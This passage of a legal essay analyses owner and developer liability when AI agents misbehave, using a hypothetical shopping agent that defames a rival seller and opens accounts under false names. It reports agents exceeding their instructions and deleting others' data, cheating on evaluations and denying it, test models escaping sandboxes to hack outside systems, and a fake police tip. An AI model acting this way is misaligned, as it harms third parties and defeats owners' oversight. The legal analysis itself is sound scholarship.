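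Dana's case is harder than Moffatt's. Moffatt was a customer asking the airline a question, which supported a duty of care, and Moffatt relied on the answer. The rival seller neither asked Dana's agent anything nor relied on what it said. The airline could have tested its chatbot against its own refund rules, but Dana has no list of true statements about the rival to check her agent against. The airline's chatbot was also there to speak for the airline, whereas Dana sent her agent to buy something. Finally, the ruling rests on carelessness, so it gives little support to the view that owners should be automatically liable for their agents' acts.

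### Where an owner can be careless

Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Gabison and Xian divide a principal's own carelessness into negligent selection, which is hiring an agent without proper checks, and negligent supervision. They think that when an AI agent picks other agents for part of a job, any fault of the principal is more likely to be one of supervision. A personal agent's instructions and permissions deserve separate attention because they are what its owner most directly controls.

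| Decision | The seller's argument | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of agent | She picked one with a bad record | She picked a popular product and could not judge the model inside it |
| Instructions | "Do what it takes" invited rule-breaking | People say this to human assistants without expecting them to defame anyone |
| Permissions | Buying tickets does not require the power to publish in her name | She had connected the account for other errands |
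| Supervision | She let it publish things she had not read | Checking every step would defeat the purpose of an agent |

The seller's best argument is probably the one about permissions, but Dana may never have granted a separate power to publish, since an agent with a web browser can post on any site with a comment box. The owner in the matplotlib case is in a much worse position, because that owner told the agent to blog and to respond to comments without asking.

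The type of harm is also an obstacle. The general duty of care in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies to conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. An agent that switched off the heating in the wrong flat might well create such a risk, but a false post does not. Courts compensate purely financial loss only in limited situations, such as Moffatt's. The seller would therefore normally raise Dana's carelessness as part of a defamation claim, not in a separate negligence claim.

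### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

A careless person is generally liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. Nobody could have predicted the sentence that Dana's agent posted. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an agent's autonomy can shield everyone involved from liability, because it obscures the foresight and intent on which existing rules depend. They propose treating features of the system as evidence about the people behind it. For example, its safety design would help show how much care those people took.

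Blycha, Myint and colleagues take the opposite view of foreseeability in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). They argue that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the precise way it comes about. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a deployer ought to know that this happens. On their account, unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a defendant cannot use it to deny foreseeability.

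In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were exploring the manhole when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

The *Wagon Mound* case (1961) shows how much liability depends on how a court describes the harm. Oil from a ship spread across Sydney harbour, fouled a wharf and later caught fire. The ship's charterers were not liable for the fire, because on the evidence they could not have known that the oil would burn on water. If the judges had described the harm simply as damage to the wharf, the charterers would have lost.

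For Dana's post, the sensible description of the risk is that an agent able to publish might publish something false about a real person. "An agent might do something its owner did not want" is too broad, since it would make nearly every harm foreseeable, and "an agent might accuse a ticket seller of fraud while looking for concert tickets" is too narrow. Anyone who uses language models has reason to know that they make things up, and the matplotlib incident made the news. But Blycha and colleagues write mainly about organisations, whose directors, unlike a concertgoer, have duties to inform themselves.

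A reasonable person may ignore a foreseeable risk if it is small enough. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman on the road outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that a reasonable club could disregard such a small risk. Whether an owner was negligent may therefore depend partly on how often agents break rules.

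### What the measured rates show

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which has covered 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

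| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If Dana's agent had the lowest of these cheating rates on every errand, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 50 errands would be about one in three. At 4.1%, the chance would be nearly nine in ten. These are rough illustrations, because many real errands offer no shortcut worth taking. Still, a person who uses an agent every day will struggle to argue that the risk is as small as that of six cricket balls in 30 years.

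The figures are weaker evidence that Dana chose badly. She could not have consulted the tracker before it existed, and owners choose a product, but its developer may change the model inside it. Reasonable care also does not require choosing the best model on the market. The ranking depends on the danger in question too. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, so an owner who worried most about hijacking could reasonably have chosen one of them.

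The seller must also show that a better choice of agent would probably have prevented the harm, because a civil claimant normally has to prove that prevention was more likely than not. Suppose, generously, that the rates for cheating also applied to false posts. Switching from the 62.8% agent to the 0.8% agent would then prevent about 99 in every 100 false posts, and switching from a 4.1% agent would prevent about four in five. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the agents that scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If its true rate were 1.2%, the switch would prevent only one false post in three, which is too few to meet that standard.

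The rates may not carry over to false posts at all, because the test measures cheating on a task rather than lying about strangers. The test is more relevant to Dana's second problem, the accounts in invented names, because the agent used them to get around a limit and finish the errand.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is more useful for showing what kinds of harm an owner might expect. It collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from sites that programmers use, and uses a language model to sort them into types. The reports include 622 of destructive actions and 73 of unauthorised communication, the type closest to Dana's post. The collectors have not verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks went without incident, so the reports cannot show how often agents misbehave.

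The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. When it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). An owner who supervises an agent by asking it whether everything went well therefore provides little supervision.

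### Answering for an agent as an employer does

If a human assistant on Dana's payroll had posted the accusation while trying to get her tickets, the seller could probably sue Dana without proving that she had done anything wrong herself. Under the American rules on vicarious liability, the wrongdoer must be an employee, meaning someone whose manner of work the employer has the right to control. People who hire independent contractors usually aren't liable for their wrongs. The employee must actually have committed a wrong, and it must fall within the scope of the job, which excludes conduct not meant to serve the employer at all.

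Software fits the scope requirement best, since a post meant to help get the tickets is part of the errand even if Dana objects to it. Her control over the agent is more doubtful. She can stop it and restrict its access, but she cannot decide how the model weighs its options, and someone who asks a company's service for a result looks more like a contractor's customer than an employer. Gabison and Xian assume enough control for their analysis, but note that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, which current language models cannot genuinely do.

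The most serious difficulty is that the employee must have committed a wrong. A program owes nobody a legal duty, so it cannot breach one, and there is no liability for Dana to take over. In *Monir v Wood* (2018), an English judge held a local party chairman liable for a defamatory tweet that a colleague had posted from the branch's account. The chairman had left the colleague to run the account, much as Dana left hers to the agent, but the colleague was a person and so could commit defamation.

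*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents that obey human laws, and argues that the law can impose duties on an AI agent without granting it rights. If legislators imposed such duties, they would close this gap, because an agent could then commit a wrong and its owner could be liable for it under something like the employer's rule.

Noam Kolt has a different reason to doubt that agency law will transfer well. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has wide discretion. But Kolt argues that the usual remedies of designing incentives, monitoring the agent and enforcing penalties may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale.

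This objection undermines the view that employers are liable because they can discipline their staff more than it undermines other justifications for vicarious liability, since Dana cannot discipline her agent by docking its wages. The argument that employers are liable because they send people out for their own benefit applies to her nearly as well as to them. But an employer can usually spread the cost over its customers, and Dana, who was buying concert tickets, has no customers.

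### Risky agents without intentions

Under the current rule for employers, Dana would face less risk of liability by sending software than by sending a person. Ayres and Balkin (2024) object to this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, arguing that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a rule that depends on intention might leave the use of these programs unregulated. They propose judging that use by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone was thinking. The responsible parties are always the people and companies that design, maintain or use the program.

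Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law often considers a person's state of mind in order to protect freedom, and a program has no freedom to protect. A speaker who fears a lawsuit over an honest mistake may keep quiet, so a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice. A program has no such fear, so the reason for the lenient rule disappears. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people behind the program acted reasonably. Where the human standard is already negligence or strict liability, they would keep it.

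On defamation, they compare a language model to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. They expect users to take reasonable steps to check its output before publishing it, at least until models invent facts so rarely that people can rely on them. This advice assumes that a human decides whether to publish. Dana handed that decision to the agent, so the natural extension is to ask whether it was reasonable to let the agent publish text that Dana hadn't read.

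The argument is weak because Dana is the one who pays, and fear of liability can silence her. Suppose her agent comments on local politics and makes a false claim about the mayor. If she had written the claim herself in good faith, the mayor would have to prove actual malice. Under the objective standard, the mayor would need to show only that she ran the agent carelessly. Ayres and Balkin conclude that listeners' rights do not justify a more lenient rule, but they say less about the owner's own freedom to speak through a machine. American courts might well require actual malice whoever drafted the words. The problem hardly arises when the false claim is about a private ticket seller, because carelessness is already the usual standard.

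### Dogs, tigers and explosives

An animal acts on its own, and nobody can sue it, so claims go to its owner or keeper. A person who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, however carefully they caged it. At common law, a dog's keeper is strictly liable if they knew or had reason to know that it had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind, although many American states have stricter statutes on dog bites.

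The rule for dogs suits agents quite well. The owner in the matplotlib case kept the agent running after complaints about its post, so an attack on somebody else would have been rather like a dog's second bite. A model that cheats in 62.8% of runs also seems abnormal for its kind, since most of the others tested cheat far less.

However, these rules cover physical harm, and the rival's injury is to its reputation and sales. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, also covers physical harm. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Using a shopping agent does not meet the first condition, and it probably does not meet the second, because people now commonly hand errands to software.

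Legislators could still make owners strictly liable. Blycha and colleagues call this an open question and warn that strict liability would be a barrier to using agents at all unless people can manage and insure the risk. How it would affect the care owners take is a separate question.

### Attribution without a legal person

Some scholars would make the AI a legal person so that the victim could sue it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think this is unnecessary. They separate legal status, which concerns whether an AI is a person in law, from attribution, which concerns whose conduct the law takes the AI's acts to be. Their third category, governance, covers liability, regulation and insurance.

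They argue that courts already attribute intent without examining a mind. A corporation has no mind, yet a court can convict it of a crime. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court held a man to a contract to sell his farm, though he said he had signed it as a joke, because the buyer reasonably took him seriously. A court could likewise treat an agent's conduct as intentional for the purpose of a particular rule and then attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the agent. Mukherjee and Chang mention a much older precedent in Roman law, which denied enslaved people legal personhood but made their masters liable for their business dealings, in full if the master had ordered the deal and otherwise up to the value of a fund the enslaved person managed.

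Lee and colleagues summarise Gervais and Nay's five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional: how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it was deployed. Dana's agent went well beyond its instructions and attacked a competitor in pursuit of its goal, so a court could plausibly treat the post as deliberate.

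The factors do not settle which human should answer for the post, a question Gervais and Nay treat separately. The further the agent strayed from what Dana asked, the more its conduct looks intentional in their sense, but the less obvious it is that Dana should pay.

Shruti Rajagopalan agrees that personhood is not the answer but sees enforcement as the real difficulty. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she observes that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human behind it, which is a practical problem whatever the legal basis for holding the owner liable. The owner in the matplotlib case came forward only anonymously, which leaves a claimant with no identified person to collect damages from.

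### The case against making owners pay

Gabison and Xian report that several American and European scholars argue for treating AI failures as product defects and holding the providers strictly liable. The argument relies on the idea that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Users may struggle to tell whether an agent has a defect, and even if they can, they may be unable to change how it works. On this view, Dana is like a driver whose brakes fail without warning.

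The comparison is fair for the wording of the post, which depended on the model. It is less convincing for the agent's access to Dana's accounts, which she decided and the developer may have known nothing about. The agent, unlike brakes, was also told to do what it takes. Gabison and Xian add that providers may refuse liability they cannot measure, since they cannot anticipate how each user will deploy the agent. The better conclusion is that owners should answer for what they control. Whether the developer should pay as well, or instead, depends on different rules.

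### Dana's post on different facts

The table gives the probable result in an American court, inferred from the rules above, if the seller is a private claimant and can prove that the accusation was false and caused damage.

| What Dana did | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to discredit the rival, true or not | She is liable as the publisher |
| Asked only for tickets, with no reason to expect the agent to post anything | She is not liable |
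| Said "do what it takes" and let the agent post from her account without her reading it | Uncertain; a jury could find her careless |
| The same, after the agent had already posted one false accusation that she knew about | She is liable for carelessness |
| Learned of the post, could delete it and left it up | She is liable from then on |

The original example falls between the second and third rows, because Dana did say "do what it takes" but nothing shows whether she had let the agent post without her reading it first. The seller therefore has a weak case. The argument would be different in England, where Dana's care over the post's truth would not in itself be a defence if a court accepted that she had published it. She would have to argue that a person who doesn't know about a post has not published it.

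In either country, the seller's best first step is to write to Dana and ask her to take the post down. If she does, the damage stops. If she refuses, the seller can rely on the fact that she knew about the post, which is much easier to prove than that she should have foreseen it.

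## Offences that depend on what the owner knew or intended

Dana's agent got round the limit of two tickets per customer by opening accounts in invented names. For a criminal charge, it is not enough to prove that the accounts were Dana's act. Most crimes also require a mental element, and Dana did not know that the accounts existed. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be prosecuted in her place, and nobody at the developer knew about the concert. A court could find that nobody is guilty, even if it treats the accounts as Dana's act and opening them knowingly would have been a crime.

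### "Do what it takes" at each level

Suppose a statute made it a crime to open a ticket account in a false name. Dana's liability would depend on which mental element the legislature chose. The table uses the grades of mental element in the Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft by the American Law Institute that many states have partly copied.

| The crime is to do it | What the prosecutor must prove | Whether "do what it takes" proves it |
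|---|---|---|
| Purposely | False accounts were what Dana was aiming at | Only if she had something like them in mind |
| Knowingly | She was aware of them, or practically certain that the agent would open them | No |
| Recklessly | She was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and ran it in gross departure from how a law-abiding person behaves | Possibly |
| Negligently | She should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care | Possibly, and more easily |
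| With no mental element | The act was hers | She is guilty whatever she said |

A prosecutor who had to prove purpose would probably argue that Dana meant the agent to break the rules if it had to. A conditional purpose like this can count. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), armed robbers planned to take cars without hurting anyone, but one of them would have used his gun if a driver had resisted. The US Supreme Court held that this was enough for a crime requiring an intent to kill or seriously injure. But the robbers had thought about shooting, whereas someone who tells an agent to "do what it takes" may well be picturing a long wait in an online queue.

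Whether an instruction shows knowledge depends heavily on when the owner gives it. Suppose the agent stops at the limit and writes, "I can get the other two under another name." If Dana then replies "do what it takes", the same words prove that she knew of the plan and probably that she intended it.

Learning about an act does not usually make a person guilty of it if it is already over, but it can if the act is still going on. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The English court treated the episode as one continuing act and upheld his conviction for assault. An owner who learns that the agent is halfway through a batch of false accounts and lets it finish is in much the same position.

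Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so people cannot escape liability by refusing to look. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the rule from criminal law, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there was a high probability that the fact existed and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to search for patents without telling him about the copying.

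An owner comes close to wilful blindness if the agent warns of a ticket limit and the owner answers "don't tell me how you do it". The messages in the matplotlib case ("you respond, dont ask me") are weaker evidence, because busy people say such things without suspecting a crime. General statistics are also weak evidence, because an owner who knows that an agent cheats in 4% of tests does not therefore believe that it is probably cheating on this errand. Leaving an agent's logs unread is hardly a deliberate step to avoid learning of a crime, since few people read them.

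Recklessness is the best fit for owners who supervise their agents badly, but it requires that the owner was actually aware of the risk. If Dana tells her agent to "do what it takes" on an errand, that looks reckless if she saw it use a false name to get a discount last month and laughed, but probably not if this is the first errand she has given it. An awkward result is that an owner who reads the agent's safety tests is easier to convict than one who never does.

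Offences without a mental element are usually minor, such as speeding. In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas driver was caught doing 77 miles per hour in a 55 zone and said that the cruise control had stuck. The appeal court upheld the conviction. It distinguished the case from one of sudden brake failure because this driver had chosen to hand part of the driving to an optional device. Dana also chose to use an agent, and under such a statute she could not use its unexpected behaviour as a defence.

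### Using an innocent agent

Under the long-standing criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty as if they had carried it out themselves.

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her own small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The English judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder. Neither the nurse nor the child was guilty of anything, and events had not followed the mother's plan, but she had intended the death and started the events that caused it.

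If Dana tells her AI agent to get into a rival's email, she cannot defend herself by pointing out that the software chose the method. US federal law does not require the intermediary to be a person. Under section 2(b) of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as though they had done it, if doing it directly would be a federal crime.

The doctrine does not help a prosecutor when the owner is innocent too, because it joins the intermediary's act to the criminal intention of the person behind it. An owner who only wanted concert tickets has no such intention. Charging her as an accessory would also fail, because an accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime.

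An agent can involve other people in an offence without any of them having the required knowledge or intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines agents that hire people through labour platforms, which takes little more than a login and a payment card. Dana's agent might pay a stranger to register an account and buy two tickets "for a friend". The stranger's liability would depend on what they knew, and Krook notes that such workers may not realise they are part of a crime. In that case the stranger and Dana are both innocent, and the software that planned the purchase cannot be guilty. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a phrase the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict.

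### Amazon v Perplexity

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, decided on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had to decide who acts when an owner's agent uses a website. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon at the user's direction. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity did not make Comet send websites a label showing that an agent was at work. Such a label would have let Amazon block the agent.

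Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and its California counterpart. The federal Act is chiefly a criminal statute, but a victim can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. did so without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do;
3. thereby obtained information;
4. obtained it from a protected computer, which includes practically any computer used in interstate commerce;
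5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in a California district court, granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending trial) against Perplexity. She had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. In her view the customers' permission was not enough, because Amazon had refused permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this extended the principle from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform can shut out a third party even if the platform's users have let it in. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal.

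Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. It added that software has no intent of its own, so any intent must be the user's. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself says the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and that Perplexity's servers direct it. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity the key to Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

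The answer turned on how the requests travel:

1. The user's browser asks Amazon's server for a page and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser, which sends Amazon the next request.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court asked whether Perplexity used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, and held that on this evidence it did not. The Assistant could not be the one entering either, because the Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The person who accessed Amazon's computers was the user.

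The judges found that neither side's main precedent closely matched the case. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and focused on whether that access was authorised. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a browser extension only recorded pages that users were visiting anyway, whereas the Assistant does the navigating.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The statute's words mean the same in a civil suit as in a prosecution, so prosecutors could also use a broad reading won by Amazon. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping it. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way.

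The ruling is narrow:

- It concerns only "access" under the two hacking statutes. The court left tort claims open and noted that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users.
- It concerns this design. The court did not decide what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely.
- It came at a preliminary stage, so it predicts who is likely to win on the evidence so far.

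On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stands.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026), whose description of the system the judges quoted, welcomed the result as sound in law and technology. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the March decision "shockingly poor", also thought the new one better, in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). But the new decision makes the answer depend on the system's technical design. If the browser ran on Perplexity's computers instead of the user's, the user might notice no difference, but Perplexity's machines would be contacting Amazon directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that such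 designs carry more risk.

internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* (2026) argues that courts look for a link between somebody's purposeful conduct and what the machine did, and that developers are again exposed to liability if they build a tool to defeat a particular barrier. Amazon and Perplexity dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's label after Amazon first blocked it, and the judges did not resolve this.

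### What the ruling means for owners

Liability falls on the user if the user is the one who accesses Amazon. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could, after the ruling, bring the same hacking claims against Perplexity's customers.

A customer who sends an agent into their own Amazon account for ordinary shopping probably does not break the hacking law. The customer certainly means to access Amazon, so the dispute would be about authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) means that people break that law if they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not if they use permitted areas for a forbidden purpose. A customer's own account is not off limits to the customer. Breaking a website's terms is more likely to lead to a contract claim, which can still be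 expensive. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a data company that defeated a hacking claim by LinkedIn over the copying of public profiles. It later accepted a judgment for $500,000 after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake profiles.

The case is harder when an agent accesses something its owner could not have accessed. Suppose Dana's agent finds a presale for fan-club members and logs in with a member's password it came across online.

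| What Dana did | Whose access | Likely position under the federal hacking law |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to use the member's password | Hers | Guilty, if the other elements are present |
| Learned of it halfway through and let it continue | Hers | Exposed from then on |
| Asked for tickets and knew nothing of the presale | Hers | Not guilty, because she did not intend to enter the members' area |

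In the last row, a prosecutor could argue that Dana intentionally accessed the ticket site and that the word "intentionally" covers only the access. This argument is unattractive because it would allow people to be convicted of accidental hacking. The US Justice Department's 2022 charging policy calls for proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

The agent and the developer do not fit the offence either. The law firm ZwillGen takes the ruling to mean that an AI agent cannot intentionally access a computer, and if the agent runs in Dana's browser, the developer has not accessed anything. The ruling establishes whose act it was more clearly than any earlier case, but it leaves nobody with the guilty mind the offence requires.

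### The BOTS Act and the invented names

Dana's extra accounts come under a different statute, the US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act), which makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that a ticket issuer uses to enforce posted purchasing limits. The Act applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

That prohibition does not mention knowledge or intent, but the next paragraph, on selling tickets obtained this way, does. A seller is liable if they took part in the circumvention, had the ability to control it, or "knew or should have known" about it. Since Congress wrote a knowledge test into the second rule, its absence from the first looks deliberate. Dana could reply that "circumventing" a barrier means getting round it on purpose. American courts tend to read a mental element into criminal statutes that do not mention one, but this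 Act is civil.

The main court test so far concerns professional resellers. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Key Investment Group. The agency said the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six (Claims Journal, 2025). The company answered that people, not bots, had made the purchases and that Ticketmaster did not really enforce its limits. In April 2026 Judge George Levi Russell III refused to dismiss the case and found that the Act can apply to purchases that are not automated, according to Pollstar. The court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

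On that reading, Dana's liability is the same whether she, her agent or a hired stranger filled in the forms. FTC guidance gives buying under fake identities as an example of circumvention. If a court follows the Ninth Circuit and treats an agent as its user's tool, Dana is the person who circumvented the limit. Her best defence on the facts would be that there was no technological measure to circumvent, if "two per customer" was only a sentence on the page and nothing in the checkout enforced it.

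Dana's knowledge matters again when a court decides on the penalty. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), before the federal district court in Maryland, the agency seeks civil penalties under section 5(m)(1)(A) of the FTC Act. These can exceed $50,000 per violation, but they require that the defendant actually knew the conduct was prohibited, or that a court can fairly infer this knowledge from objective circumstances. Pollstar (2025) reported that the resellers had already argued in their own lawsuit that they lacked the required knowledge. Dana could make that argument fairly easily, but it is hard for a business with thousands of accounts.

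| What Dana knew | Did she break the BOTS Act? | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the tickets arrived | Probably, if the site had a technological control | Unlikely |
| The agent asked about a second name and she agreed | Yes, on the same condition | Possible |
| Nothing at the time, but she resells the tickets after finding out | Yes, for the resale as well | Possible |

The last row could easily apply to her. The tickets are for the wrong night and non-refundable, so reselling them is the obvious way to get her $580 back. But she could have stopped or restricted the agent, which may well count as the "ability to control" the circumvention, and by the time she resells the tickets she knows about it anyway.

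On (b), Dana therefore probably broke a federal statute but probably committed no crime under it. The FTC or a state attorney general could in theory get an order against her, and a state could seek compensation. Neither is likely to act over two extra seats. More likely, the seller will cancel the tickets and close her account under its own terms.

Under British regulations from 2018, by contrast, using software to buy more tickets than a limit allows is a crime only if the person intends to exceed the limit and intends somebody to profit. Dana wanted to go to a concert and did not know about the extra accounts, so she would meet neither condition.

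### Test agents in real systems

The clearest examples of the gap involve AI companies rather than private owners. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic left the closed environments where the companies were testing them, reached the open internet and entered other organisations' systems. A person who did that on purpose would have committed a crime.

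The design that protected Perplexity would not help these companies. Each ran its own agents, with no customer's computer in between, so a court could readily find that the company had accessed the victims' machines. A prosecutor would have more trouble proving intent. Anthropic reported in September that its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, and that a configuration mistake had connected them to real systems. On that account, staff intended to test hacking skills on a practice target, and nobody intended to enter a stranger's computer. Recklessness would be easier to argue, particularly after the first incident, but the offence Amazon relied on requires intentional access.

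Anthropic has also disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). False-reporting offences generally require that the person knew the report was false. If no employee knew that a report was being sent, none knew that it was false.

Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody liable. The warning is right about crimes that require intent but too broad if applied to all liability, because a victim can still sue whoever was careless, and California is suing OpenAI over the July break-in.

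When an agent breaks a rule to finish an errand, its owner gets what they asked for, and an owner who gives vague instructions and asks no questions can keep getting it. Prosecutors would have to prove wilful blindness each time, and that test was not designed for people who are merely happy not to know. Some would say that there is no gap to fill, because criminal law has never punished somebody for every harm. Nobody goes to prison when a branch falls on a passer-by, for example, but an agent, unlike a branch, is pursuing its owner's goals.

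### Ways to close the gap

Legislators could require owners to limit what an agent can reach, keep its logs, and stop it once somebody complains. The offence would then be failing to take these precautions, and a prosecutor would not have to prove anything about the agent's particular act. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He had left hygiene to subordinates but had the authority to fix the problem, and was fined $250. That approach suits people who run businesses with staff and inspectors. Private owners have much less idea of what precautions to take, so their duties would have to be short and specific. The duty to stop an agent after a complaint is probably the easiest to justify.

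A second approach is a new offence of reckless deployment, which would apply to an owner who knew that an agent was likely to commit a certain kind of crime and ran it anyway. It would cover the owner whose agent had already used false names, without treating the owner as having intended the next false account. Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, but would require intent for an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards. Common knowledge is hard to establish for a technology that changes every few months. Strict liability would also need an exception for hijacking. In England, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control can be guilty without being at fault, but in 2013 the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction because police had broken down the owner's door and let the dog out. An owner whose agent is hijacked by planted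 text has a similar excuse.

Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would remove the question of intent. That is defensible when the owner owes damages, but much harder to defend when the penalty is prison, because careless people would be convicted of crimes that legislators reserved for deliberate wrongdoers.

The remaining proposal is to prevent the unlawful act. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following agents, which would be loyal to their owners but refuse to break the law for them. Earlier writers imagined translating statutes into code, rule by rule. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read a law and reason about how it applies. Their priority is constitutional and criminal law in high-stakes settings such as government, so a ticket limit would be a marginal case, but such an agent would have stopped at two tickets and told Dana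 why.

An agent that refuses unlawful requests would prevent some offences and leave the owner to decide whether to go ahead with others. If Dana reads "the limit is two per customer" and finds a way to get the agent to exceed it, she has acted knowingly, and the ordinary offences apply to her without any new law.

However, how reliably an agent refuses depends on its model, and Gray Swan's cheating rates differed enormously between models. Judging what the law forbids is also harder than judging whether a test is rigged, and an agent that refuses whenever it is unsure would be useless for many lawful errands. Owners who run open models on their own machines can remove the refusals. Krook's offence of knowingly bypassing safeguards would be easier to prove against owners who do this than most, because people rarely remove a model's safeguards by accident.

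## Dividing responsibility between the owner and the developer

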